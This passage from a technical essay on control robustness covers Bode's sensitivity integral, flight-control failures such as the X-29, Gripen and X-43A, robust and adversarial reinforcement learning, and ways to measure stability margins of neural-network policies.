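Better design could avoid the failures in Doyle's example. Other limits come from the plant and its hardware, and no controller removes them. Gunter Stein, a co-author of the adaptive-control paper, made this the subject of a 1989 lecture, "Respect the Unstable", which Stein (2003) later published. It centres on a result that goes back to Hendrik Bode:

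$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_j \operatorname{Re} p_j.$$

The sum runs over the unstable poles of the plant and controller. Where feedback reduces disturbances, the sensitivity $|S|$ is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. Reduction at some frequencies must therefore be offset by amplification at others, and an unstable plant increases the amplification needed. The formula applies to linear loops whose gain eventually falls faster than $1/\omega$. It did not apply to the toy plasma with $k=2$, which had $|S|=1$ at every frequency, only because the actuator had no lag.

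In principle, a designer could spread the amplification thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. Stein objects that the loop gain would then have to follow a precise curve at frequencies where nobody knows the plant well. He defines the available bandwidth $\Omega_a$ as the frequency up to which the real loop stays close to its design. If all the amplification has to fit below $\Omega_a$, and the controller spreads it evenly, the peak of $|S|$ for a plant with one unstable pole $p$ is

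$$|S|_{\max} = e^{\pi p/\Omega_a}.$$

| Available bandwidth divided by $p$ | Smallest possible peak of $\lvert S\rvert$ | Distance of the Nyquist curve from $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 23 | 0.04 |

Balancing a stick on the hand shows the effect. A stick of length $\ell$ falls at a rate $p=\sqrt{g/\ell}$, so a shorter stick falls faster, while a person's available bandwidth stays at about 2 hertz. Below a length of about 45 centimetres, the smallest possible peak rises steeply.

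Stein recommends an available bandwidth of at least ten times the unstable pole. For a plasma with a growth rate of 400 per second, this means 4,000 radians per second, or about 640 hertz. A smooth neural policy can't avoid this limit for small deviations, because its linearization at the operating point forms a linear loop with the plant, and Bode's sensitivity integral applies to that loop. Far from the operating point the policy can behave differently, but actuator limits start to matter there.

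A related theorem in the lecture explains Doyle's example. $S$ must be 0 at every unstable pole of the loop and 1 at every zero with a positive real part. All of Doyle's LQG controllers have a zero at $s=1/2$, close to the plant's double pole at $s=1$, so the peak of $|S|$ is at least $(1.5/0.5)^2 = 9$ for any weights. The zero belongs to the controller, so a different design can move it. The recovered design above puts it at 0.04, which lowers the minimum peak to 1.2.

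### The X-29 and a later check of the calculation

The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings and an unstable pole of up to 6 per second, so a small pitch error could double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein put its available bandwidth at 40 radians per second. With a realistic shape for $S$, the smallest possible peak of $S$ was about 1.75, and a controller designed to match reached a phase margin of 35 degrees, short of the 45 degrees required by the military specification. Several design teams argued for years over who was making a mistake before they accepted that no controller would meet the specification. The aircraft flew with an exemption, and the loop measured in flight closely matched the calculated one.

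In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) rechecked this analysis with detailed linear models. The integral held to every decimal place calculated, and 40 radians per second was a reasonable value for the available bandwidth, but Stein had wrongly attributed that limit to structural vibration and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer traced it to an actuator pole at 20 radians per second, whose effect the control law partly offset. The available bandwidth therefore depends on the controller as well as the hardware.

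Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft. The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structural vibrations also begin at about half the frequency. A bandwidth estimate based on the hardware alone predicted better robustness than the detailed models showed. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design, and prefers margins calculated from linearized models together with simulation. The integral is exact, so the imprecision comes from the estimate of $\Omega_a$.

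### Rate limits and the Gripen accidents

A prototype of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, an unstable fighter, crashed on landing on 2 February 1989. In the notes to the printed lecture, Stein attributes the accident to unstable oscillations involving actuator saturation. Saab redesigned and retested the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded. A prototype of the American F-22 also went into unstable oscillations in 1992.

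These actuators were limited in speed. A control surface that can move at no more than $R$ degrees per second can follow a sine wave of amplitude $A$ and frequency $\omega$ only if $A\omega$ is below $R$. If the command requires twice the maximum rate, the surface moves in a triangle wave that is about 21 per cent smaller than the command and lags it by about 38 degrees. That lag would use up most of a 45-degree phase margin, and it increases as the oscillation grows.

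Stein simulated this on his X-29 design. Small commands gave an ordinary linear response. Larger ones drove the control surface to its maximum rate, and commands only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge. More generally, he argues that limited actuators can stabilize an unstable plant only locally, as the toy plasma's finite region of attraction showed. Lowering the controller's bandwidth helps with rate limits, but because of the Bode integral it also worsens the small-signal margins.

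The Gripen accidents show that a gain or phase margin from a linear model can't rule out this kind of failure. They don't show that a loop with adequate margins failed, because Stein gives no computed margins for the aircraft.

### The X-43A, whose margins came from wrong models

The loss of the first X-43A on 2 June 2001 is a better documented failure of computed margins. The X-43A was an unpiloted hypersonic research vehicle, and a modified Pegasus rocket was to carry it to its test speed after release from a B-52. According to FlightGlobal, the rocket began to oscillate in roll as it pitched up. A control surface failed under load 13.5 seconds after release, and the vehicle went out of control.

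The investigation board found no single cause. NASA (2003) attributed the loss to a control system design with deficiencies in several areas of modelling, which "overestimated the system's margins". Aviation Week's *In Brief* reported that the errors concerned the fin actuators, the aerodynamics and the model's parameters. The engineers may have calculated the margins correctly for the model they used.

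The case study *The X-43 Fin Actuation System Problem* traces part of that model to the Pegasus, which the engineers treated as off-the-shelf equipment. They adapted its existing structural models to a more demanding flight, including the compliance of the fins (how far they give under load). Errors in compliance could "eat up" margins. Reusing a proven model saved work, but the Pegasus's earlier success came under different flight conditions.

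### How engineers choose the uncertainty set

Engineers often rely on precedent, as they did for the military margins and the X-43A's launch models. The X-59 project first adopted the standard margins of 6 dB and 45 degrees. When these were hard to meet in some flight conditions, engineers did a separate analysis and set lower requirements for this aircraft and its mission. Grauer notes that the standard values are meant to cover an aircraft's whole service life, which is a fair reason to relax them for a research aircraft. The X-59 is also an example of how the difficulty of meeting a margin can influence how much margin a project requires.

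Another approach is to assign a range to each uncertain parameter and simulate random combinations. Baumann, Bahm and colleagues did this for the research vehicle, not the rocket that failed, in *The X-43A Six Degree of Freedom Monte Carlo Analysis*. They found the vehicle's controller robust to the preflight uncertainties and used the results to choose cases for hardware tests. Such an analysis covers many combinations of errors but can't reveal an effect missing from the simulation or a parameter whose true value lies outside its assigned range.

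### The case for certificates

The best defence of certificates is that they come with the conditions under which they fail, so engineers know what to measure. Doyle's loop fails if the actuator is 6 per cent too strong, and anyone can calculate this before building the loop. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design. The adaptive proofs listed the relative degree among their assumptions, and Rohrs and colleagues used that assumption to find the frequencies that would break the loop. Engineers measured the X-29's margins in flight and knew how far those margins fell short of the specification. A neural policy whose margins are untested may be as robust as any of these controllers, but engineers can't tell from a record of successful runs which quantity to check next.

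This defence is convincing for errors engineers can measure, such as an actuator's gain or a computer's delay. It is weaker for high-frequency dynamics, which are hard to measure, and for effects nobody thought to include. Large deviations are also hard to test, because a test near the edge of the region of attraction may destroy the plant.

Someone must also enforce the conditions. Stein's other example is the Chernobyl reactor, which was stable at full power but unstable at low power. Written rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power. On the night of the accident in 1986, the operators held it at 200 and had switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the control rods moved in at their maximum rate, which was too slow. Stein blames the designers for relying on written rules when reliable hardware could have enforced the limit.

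A proof about the control law also does not cover failures of the computer that runs it. The X-29 had three digital channels that voted on each command, and three analogue backups because an error in shared software can affect all the digital channels at once. Stein warns that voting becomes difficult if small differences between sensors can grow into large differences between commands, as happens when each channel adapts or integrates separately. Engineers would have to check a neural policy with memory for the same problem.

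### Why these cases give no failure rate

Doyle's paper used a single plant to disprove the general claim that optimal estimation and optimal control together guarantee a stability margin. But he chose the plant and the weights to make that point, so the example can't show how often practical LQG designs are fragile. The same is true of the examples of nonrobust model-predictive control.

Accident reports can show that a kind of failure happens in real systems, and investigators can often trace it to a particular assumption, but the reports cover only the loops that failed. Two Gripen crashes and one lost X-43A don't give a failure rate without the number of flights by aircraft with comparable margins. The X-29 completed 374 flights without incident despite missing its required phase margin, but if those flights are treated as independent runs, like those of the toy plasma, they are still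 consistent with a loss rate of up to 0.8 per cent. To estimate how much a certificate lowers the risk, researchers would need to follow comparable groups of certified and uncertified controllers and record both their operating hours and their failures.

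## Robust reinforcement learning: training against perturbations in simulation

The controllers in the last section failed on plants that differed from their models. Robust reinforcement learning includes such differences in training. Between runs, the simulator can change a mass, weaken an actuator or push on the plant, and the policy is trained to achieve a high reward under all these changes. This requires only a simulator, so it works for plants and networks that are too large for the proofs described earlier. However, a high return under perturbation is weaker evidence of stability than a margin or a certificate.

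### Averages, worst cases and adversaries

Let $\theta$ stand for the uncertain parameters of the plant, and let $J(\pi,\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on that plant. Domain randomization draws $\theta$ from a distribution $p$ and maximizes the average return:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\,J(\pi,\theta).$$

A robust Markov decision process uses the worst case over an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ instead:

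$$\max_\pi\; \inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\,J(\pi,P).$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state after a given state and command. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, trace this objective to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. If the set allows a different $P$ at every state and time step, dynamic programming can solve the problem one step at a time. The plant may then also change during a run, which is a harsher test than an unknown but constant mass. Methods that vary physical parameters typically hold them fixed within each run, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025).

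Finding the worst plant for every candidate policy usually takes too much computation. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second network, the adversary, which applies forces to chosen points on the simulated robot. Its reward is the negative of the policy's. Training alternates between the two networks, holding one fixed while the other improves. The designer sets the largest force the adversary can apply. If this force is too large, the policy can't do its task at all and learns nothing.

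Other objectives lie between the average and the worst case. Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst share of runs, for example the worst tenth. Distributionally robust methods consider every distribution close to an estimated one. Risk-sensitive methods average an exponential function of the cost, which gives high-cost runs more weight.

### Two plants and four objectives

The plant $x^+ = 2x + bu$ from the section on model-predictive control shows how these objectives differ. The actuator strength $b$ is normally 1, but in one training run out of 100 it is 0.5. Each run starts at $x=1$ and lasts ten steps. The policy is $u=-Kx$ and the return is minus the total of $x^2+3u^2$, so the cost of a run is

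$$(1+3K^2)\sum_{t=0}^{9}(2-bK)^{2t}.$$

The loop is stable with the normal actuator for gains between 1 and 3, and with the weak one for gains between 2 and 6. Any gain between 2 and 3 therefore stabilizes the loop with either actuator.

| Objective | Best $K$ | Factor per step, normal | Factor per step, weak | Cost, normal | Cost, weak | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal plant only | 1.549 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 10.3 | 937 | 19.6 |
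| Average over all runs | 1.88 | 0.12 | 1.06 | 11.8 | 207 | 13.7 |
| Worst tenth of runs | 2.19 | −0.19 | 0.91 | 16.0 | 73 | 16.5 |
| Worst plant | 2.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 40.2 |

Domain randomization reduces the average cost by 30 per cent and slows the growth on the weak plant from 23 to 6 per cent per step. But the policy with the lowest average cost is still unstable on that plant, so every gain that stabilizes both plants has a higher average cost. The worst-case policy is stable on both, but its cost on the normal plant is almost four times that of the policy designed for that plant alone. The policy in the third row is also the distributionally robust solution if up to 10 per cent of actuators may be weak.

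### Why a high return does not prove stability

The policy with the lowest average cost is unstable in this example because the runs are short. With 20 steps instead of 10, the best gain rises to about 2.04, which barely stabilizes the weak plant. If the runs never ended, every gain below 2 would have an infinite average cost.

Longer runs help less when the reward per step is bounded, as it was for the flexible rod on a cart. A plant that appears in 1 per cent of runs can then change the average reward by at most 1 per cent of the reward's range, however long the runs are.

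Discounting has a similar effect to a short run. Many algorithms multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\beta^t$, with $\beta$ slightly below 1. A deviation that grows by a factor $c$ per step still has a finite discounted quadratic penalty if $\beta c^2 < 1$. For $\beta=0.99$ and a controller running at 10 kHz, this condition holds for instabilities that grow at up to 50 per second, which is faster than the example vertical growth rates for ITER.

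Training on sampled plants can miss a dangerous one. If a fault affects one plant in 100, a random sample of 50 has a 60 per cent chance of containing no plant with that fault.

Worst-case training doesn't completely solve this problem, because the adversary is also learned and may not find the worst perturbation. The policy's return against it is therefore only an upper bound on the true worst-case return. An adversary that could change only one actuator's gain at a time would miss the instability of the spinning satellite described earlier.

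### When an adversary gives an H-infinity guarantee

For linear plants with quadratic costs, an adversarial objective can provide a proof. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study the plant $x^+=Ax+Bu+Cw$, where the adversary controls $w$. The policy minimizes and the adversary maximizes

$$\sum_t \left(x_t^\top Qx_t + u_t^\top R_u u_t - w_t^\top R_w w_t\right).$$

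The last term penalizes the adversary's effort. If the policy keeps the adversary's best result finite, with a small allowance at the boundary, the gain from $w$ to the weighted state and command is below a known limit. H-infinity synthesis enforces the same bound. By the small-gain theorem, the loop then remains stable under every model error below a corresponding size, including nonlinear and time-varying errors.

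With signs adjusted so that useful gains are positive, their one-state example is $x^+=2.7x+0.45u+0.15w$, with $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=1.44^2$. For $u=-Kx$, the gain from $w$ to the state and command is

$$\frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1-|2.7-0.45K|},$$

and it has to stay below 1.44.

| $K$ | Factor per step without $w$ | Gain from $w$ | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.63 | 1.91 | no |
| 5.5 (equilibrium of the game) | 0.23 | 1.08 | yes |
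| 6.6 | −0.27 | 1.37 | yes |

All three policies stabilize the nominal plant. A policy that meets the limit also tolerates any error block with gain below $1/1.44$, or 0.69. Such errors include a reduction of the input coefficient from 0.45 to 0.35, which would destabilize the loop with $K=4.6$ and make deviations grow by 9 per cent per step.

### How alternating training can diverge

Zhang, Hu and Başar used exact gradients and showed that the alternating procedure of Pinto and colleagues can still destabilize even this one-state loop. The adversary acts through $w=Lx$.

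1. Suppose training starts with $K=4.6$ and improves the adversary first. As $L$ approaches 2.47, the loop approaches instability while the cost per step is still positive, at about $9.5x^2$. The total cost therefore grows without limit, and the adversary's training drives the loop unstable.
2. Suppose training starts with $K=6.6$, which meets the H-infinity limit. The adversary now converges to $L=-2.56$. With this adversary fixed, the policy's cost per step is $(K^2-12.6)x^2$, because the objective subtracts the adversary's effort. Once $K$ falls below 3.55, the cost per step is negative, so a larger state lowers the total cost. The policy's training continues to reduce $K$ until the loop becomes unstable at 2.92.

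The second failure shows that training needs both a good starting policy and an adversary that keeps up with changes in the policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the adversary to its optimum after each small change to the policy. They prove that if the first policy meets the H-infinity limit, all later ones do too, and the policies converge to the game's equilibrium. To find a suitable starting policy, they first lower the H-infinity norm directly. Starting from $K=4.6$, this was enough for simpler training schemes to converge as well.

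In ordinary LQR training, the cost goes to infinity as the loop approaches instability, so an algorithm that reduces the cost in small enough steps keeps the loop stable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, showed that the cost can stay finite at the boundary of an H-infinity constraint, so reducing it does not automatically preserve robustness. Two of their three training methods nevertheless preserve the constraint. Their results cover a form of risk-sensitive control as a special case, and *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* likewise uses an equivalence between exponential risk and a game against an adversary.

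These guarantees do not carry over to neural policies. Pinto and colleagues limited the size of the adversary's force instead of penalizing its energy. In the linear example, a model error $\Delta A$ acts like a disturbance $\Delta A\,x$, which grows with the state. A force limit therefore covers the error only for small deviations, whereas the H-infinity bound covers deviations of every size on a linear plant. There is also no proof that the alternating procedure brings the networks to an equilibrium.

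Adversarial training can still produce good policies. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies on each of five simulated tasks. On four of them, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average reward than ordinary ones even in tests without disturbances, and on the fifth, an easy pendulum task, the two performed similarly. But according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, when a plant is hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy, and too strong an adversary can reduce robustness.

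### Learning Doyle's fragile controller

Reward maximization can also reproduce a known fragile design. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) trained a linear controller with two memory states and four adjustable parameters on a sampled version of Doyle's LQG example, using the negative of the LQG cost as the reward. They ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from each of 30,000 random starting points and kept the best result.

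| Controller | Cost | Gain factors tolerated | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.980 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best learned policy | 148,800 | 0.963 to 1.011 | 0.33° |

The learned policy came within about 8 per cent of the optimal cost, but an actuator 1.1 per cent too strong would destabilize it. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated rewards and gradients exactly from the model to simulate a learner with unlimited data. The poor margins therefore come from the objective, and more data would only have brought the policy closer to the fragile optimum.

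Training with more process noise makes the margins smaller in this example. The noise doesn't depend on the policy's commands, so it doesn't imitate an error in the actuator's gain. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the command by $1+\delta$ during training, with $\delta$ drawn uniformly between $-b$ and $b$. They did 20 training runs at each value of $b$, up to 0.4. Increasing $b$ raised the disk margin but worsened performance, so adjusting $b$ is a simple way to trade performance for robustness.

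The second example was a simplified flexible aircraft with a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped vibration ten times faster. Twenty-five training runs without perturbations gave policies with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the LQG optimum of 0.0072. The gain increase that their disk margins guaranteed they could tolerate ranged from 1.3 to 31 per cent. Policies with similar costs can thus have very different margins, which an engineer who compared only costs would miss. Perturbed training again improved the margins but worsened performance.

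This is good evidence that perturbing the right part of the loop can restore robustness, but both plants were linear and the policies had at most six parameters. The exact calculation also used an infinite-horizon reward, so the cost is infinite if a sampled $\delta$ stays constant and destabilizes the loop. In a short simulated run, the same $\delta$ might add only a small penalty.

Designers using this method must still choose $b$ before training. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, avoid this by treating return and a stability margin as two objectives. Their algorithm looks for all policies whose return can't improve without reducing the margin, so designers can choose among them after training.

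### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues put 17 robust learning algorithms into one software library and tested them under 273 configurations of perturbations. The perturbations changed the plant's dynamics, the measurements, the commands, the rewards or the delay, sometimes in combination. The robust methods outperformed standard ones on average, but both groups did much worse as the perturbations grew. The kind of perturbation a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it performed best, so an engineer can't infer from a method's name or purpose which plants its policies will tolerate.

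Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied how widely to randomize the training plants in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained three common algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, on 18 control tasks at five levels of randomization, from a single nominal plant to a very wide spread. They then tested the policies on simulated plants near the nominal one and on plants shifted away from it. The shifted plants were all outside the training range at the two narrowest levels and inside it at the two widest.

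All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, and none had a consistent advantage. The benefit depended on the task, the algorithm, the training range and the test plants, so a wider training range is not always better. Designers face a similar choice about how much uncertainty to include when they set the uncertainty weight for H-infinity synthesis.

Some newer methods do not randomize the simulator. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training on a single plant, with a generative model that produces difficult but plausible trajectories. In tests with varied physical parameters, the method outperformed domain randomization and other robust methods in most environments. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that training against disturbance forces also improved robustness to errors in mass, most clearly on a double inverted pendulum. This is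 plausible because an error in mass acts like an extra force that depends on the motion. Both results come from the developers' own simulations.

### Certified returns and certified commands

Some methods prove a bound on a policy's return or commands under perturbation, but such a bound does not necessarily imply stability.

The policy with $K=1.88$ from the two-plant example shows why. Its ten-step cost is at most 208 for every actuator strength from 0.5 to 1. This bound correctly certifies the worst-case return, but the loop is unstable for every strength below 0.53. The policy's command also changes by at most $1.88\varepsilon$ when the measurement changes by $\varepsilon$. This second bound doesn't depend on the plant, so it holds whether or not the loop is stable.

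A bound on return proves convergence if it covers an infinite, undiscounted run and the cost at every step is at least a fixed multiple of the squared deviation $x^2$. The sum of the squared deviations is then finite, so the deviations go to zero. A similar argument shows that the optimal cost is a Lyapunov function in model-predictive control. A bound on the command can also help prove stability, for example through the small-gain theorem, but only together with a bound on the plant.

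### What simulation can include that linear margins omit

The strongest reason to train against perturbations is that a simulator can include saturation, rate limits, friction, contact and large deviations, which a linear margin leaves out. For example, linear margins could not distinguish the faulty sensor from the weak power supply in the toy plasma with a tanh controller. Simulated runs that start at $0.4U$ do distinguish them, because the plasma returns only with the faulty sensor. Training on such runs penalizes policies that lose the plasma.

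Perturbed training can also handle systems that are too complex for the corresponding theory. *Taming the Adversary* notes that the differential games behind H-infinity control give strong guarantees but become intractable beyond low-dimensional systems. Domain randomization requires only more simulated runs. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) lists successful uses in robot manipulation, walking, driving and indoor drone flight, including policies trained in simulation that worked on real robots. The LIGO controller discussed later was also trained with randomization.

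Such successes show that the training range was often wide enough for the machines and conditions tested, but they don't measure how much margin remains. A simulator that omits fast actuator dynamics can reward a policy for using a gain that the real actuator can't support. A linear margin is particularly useful for such errors because it covers unmodelled gain and phase changes without the engineer having to simulate their cause.

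## Measured margins of neural policies

A neural policy is nonlinear, so it has no transfer function to read a margin from. Engineers can still measure margins after training by differentiating the network at its operating point and analysing the resulting linear loop, by adding gain or delay until the loop fails, or by injecting sine waves and recording the response. These methods can give different answers for the same policy because each tests deviations of a different size.

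### Differentiating the network

The calculation starts from the state where the closed loop actually comes to rest, which may be slightly off the target. For a plant $dx/dt = f(x,u)$ and a policy $u=\pi(x)$, small deviations from that state follow the matrix

$$A_{cl} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}}_{A_s} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}}_{A_\pi}.$$

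Training software already computes derivatives such as $\partial\pi/\partial x$. The eigenvalues of $A_{cl}$ show whether the loop is stable for small deviations. The delay margin is the smallest $\tau$ at which the equation

$$\det\left(A_s + A_\pi e^{-\lambda\tau} - \lambda I\right) = 0$$

has a root $\lambda$ on the imaginary axis. The linearized policy also has a transfer function, which gives the gain, phase and disk margins.

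If the policy has memory, its stored values are states of the closed loop, and the engineer must also differentiate the rule that updates them. Suppose a policy for the toy plasma smooths the displacement with a time constant $T$ and then multiplies it by $-2$. The command doesn't respond instantly to a new measurement, so its direct derivative is zero, while its settled gain is 2. The engineer can't determine stability from either number alone, because the full linear loop is stable only if $T$ is shorter than $1/\gamma$.

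ReLU networks, such as the pendulum policy in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), are piecewise linear. A derivative therefore gives exact margins for deviations that stay within one linear piece, but it gives no margin for deviations that leave that piece.

The derivative can also give the wrong answer about stability when the operating point lies on a kink. For example, the plant $x^+=2x+u$ is stable under a ReLU policy with gain 1.5 for positive $x$ and 1.1 for negative $x$, because each step multiplies the state by 0.5 on the positive side and 0.9 on the negative side. But common software assigns a ReLU unit a slope of zero at its kink, so differentiating the policy at $x=0$ gives zero feedback and an unstable loop. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) defines the stability margin of such a policy as the smaller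 of the margins on its two sides, which is 0.1 here. This rule is safe for a plant with one state, but with several states, switching between two pieces can destabilize a loop even if each piece alone would be stable.

### Delay margins of 27 quadrotor networks

*On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou, 2018) uses differentiation to study networks that fly a simulated quadrotor in a vertical plane. The networks take position, velocity and pitch angle as inputs and output thrust and pitch rate commands. Izzo and colleagues trained them to imitate 200,000 optimal flights to a hovering point, and chose smooth activations to avoid the problems caused by the kinks in ReLUs. They varied the depth from one to nine hidden layers and the width from 50 to 200 units.

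All 27 networks were stable at hover, but the delay they tolerated varied widely. The table gives four of them.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Mean absolute error against optimal commands | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.0282 | 134 ms |
| 3 | 100 | 0.0072 | 22 ms |
| 9 | 50 | 0.0074 | 91 ms |
| 9 | 200 | 0.0060 | 24 ms |

The three networks with one hidden layer tolerated 134 to 140 milliseconds of delay. The 24 deeper ones tolerated 22 to 91 milliseconds, with a median of about 41. Izzo and colleagues found no clear relation between these values and the architecture. Two networks with almost the same error differed by a factor of four in the delay they tolerated. The lowest value, 22 milliseconds, is only about two sampling periods of a controller running at 100 hertz.

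The least accurate networks had the largest delay margins, probably because the optimal command they were imitating jumps at the hovering point. A network that follows the jump closely needs a steep slope there, which acts as a high gain, while a shallow network smooths the jump out. Izzo and colleagues report one network for each combination of depth and width, so some of the variation among the deeper networks may come from the randomness of training. Training each architecture several times would show how much of it does.

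### Accurate networks that fail to stabilize

Low error on test data doesn't guarantee even basic stability. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) trained networks to imitate optimal control of an unstable, Burgers-type flow equation with 64 states and two inputs. They trained each architecture on five sizes of training set, with ten random trials per size. They then checked the eigenvalues of the linearized loop and ran 100 simulations from the edge of the training region.

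Standard networks needed high test accuracy before they were even locally stable, and some very accurate ones still failed in simulation. One followed the optimal trajectory closely until about $t=15$ and then became unstable, so a shorter run would have counted as a success.

A small error in the command can hide a large error in its slope. Suppose a network for the toy plasma should compute $u=-2y$, but actually computes

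$$u = -2y + 0.01\sin(150y).$$

The command is never wrong by more than 0.01. At $y=0$, however, the ripple has a slope of 1.5 and reduces the feedback gain from 2 to 0.5, which is too low to stabilize the plasma. The plasma drifts away from the centre and settles about 0.01 to one side. Differentiation correctly shows that the centre is unstable, but not that the plasma stays so close to it. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove more generally that if the largest command error is small enough, trajectories that start close to the target end up within a distance of it proportional to that error.

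They also proposed networks that add a learned correction to an LQR:

$$u = \sigma\bigl(u_f - K(x-x_f) + \mathcal N(x) - \mathcal N(x_f)\bigr).$$

Here $x_f$ is the target, $u_f$ is the command that holds the plant there, $\mathcal N$ is the network and $\sigma$ is a smooth limit on the command. Subtracting $\mathcal N(x_f)$ lets the loop rest exactly at the target. Every controller of this form, including those trained on little data, stabilized the plant in all simulations. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues attribute the local stability to the LQR's large margins, which tolerate the network's slope errors. They did not measure how much gain or delay margin remained.

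### Adding gain or delay until the loop fails

The gain and delay tests described earlier for linear loops also work on a policy that an engineer can run but not differentiate, and their results automatically include the effects of saturation, kinks and memory. Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, used these tests on a simulated missile autopilot. Their network sets the gains of a conventional three-loop autopilot as flight conditions change, rather than commanding the fins directly.

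To find the gain margin, they raised a gain before the actuator to the point of instability. They then replaced the gain with a delay $\Delta t$, increased it until the loop became unstable, and read the frequency $f$ of the resulting oscillation. The phase margin in degrees is

$$\text{PM} = 360\,f\,\Delta t.$$

At altitudes of 6, 8 and 10 kilometres, the autopilot had a gain margin above 6 dB and a phase margin above 45 degrees, which meets the usual aerospace values. In separate runs, it kept tracking when the aerodynamic coefficients were off by up to 40 per cent, although its training included no such errors. But the procedure only raises the gain, so it gives no lower gain limit, which matters for an unstable airframe. The result may also depend largely on the conventional autopilot structure, so it is weak evidence about networks that command an actuator directly.

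Turchetta and colleagues estimated margins from test runs alone, using a binary search that finds the largest tolerable delay among 64 candidates in about six tests. Their plant was a Furuta pendulum, an upright pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. Each test consisted of five 5-second runs, and the controller passed if the pendulum stayed within 4 degrees of vertical and the arm within 8 degrees during the last second of every run. Some controllers passed but proved unstable in longer simulations.

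For each objective, Turchetta and colleagues trained five controllers in simulation and ran each five times on the real pendulum. The controllers were linear, with four gains, so the experiment tests the measurement method rather than neural networks, but it shows that measured margins can predict behaviour on hardware.

| Training objective | Failures, standard pendulum | Failures, motor noise | Failures, pendulum 2 g heavier |
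|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Return and delay margin | 32% | 20% | 84% |
| Return and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They suggest that the gain margin worked better because it was less noisy to estimate.

The result of such a test depends on what counts as failure. With $k=2$, the toy plasma with the tanh policy from earlier has a small-signal delay margin of $0.605/\gamma$. At a delay of $0.7/\gamma$, small deviations grow, but the effective gain falls as they grow. An approximate calculation predicts a steady oscillation with an amplitude just under half of $U$, the maximum command. This loop would pass if failure means that the plasma runs away, but would fail if the oscillation must die out.

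### Sine waves and the describing function

The third method measures how a policy responds to a sine wave of a chosen amplitude. The policy distorts the wave, and the engineer keeps only the part of the output at the input frequency. The gain and phase of that part relative to the input form the describing function, which depends on amplitude as well as frequency. For the tanh policy, the describing function has no phase shift, and its gain falls as the amplitude grows.

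| Amplitude of displacement | Effective gain | Lower gain limit | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| very small | 2.00 | 0.50 | $0.61/\gamma$ |
| $0.5\,U$ | 1.62 | 0.62 | $0.71/\gamma$ |
| $0.8\,U$ | 1.30 | 0.77 | $0.84/\gamma$ |

With larger signals, the loop tolerates less loss of gain but more delay, so a single pair of margins doesn't describe it. The rippled policy's gain depends strongly on amplitude. Differentiating the policy gives a gain of 0.5, but a sine wave of amplitude 0.1 gives 1.96, because the wave averages over many ripples.

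The describing function works best when the plant filters out the distortion. It also assumes that the loop fails by oscillating around the operating point, but the toy plasma can fail by drifting to one side. For $k=2$, the effective gain reaches 1 at an amplitude of about $1.16\,U$, but the plasma runs away whenever it starts beyond $0.958\,U$. As with a linear loop, small sine waves are gentler than added gain or delay, so they are a sensible first test on hardware.

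### A procedure for one policy

An engineer with a trained policy and a simulator can combine the methods as follows.

1. Freeze the weights and switch off any random exploration. Choose where to test the loop, usually at the command to each actuator, and include the real sampling rate and computing delay.
2. Run the loop until it settles. Record the resting state, the command and the policy's stored values. If they never settle, the linear method doesn't apply.
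3. Differentiate the plant, the policy and the policy's memory at that point. Check the eigenvalues and calculate the gain, phase, delay and disk margins, using the multi-loop disk margin if the plant has several actuators.
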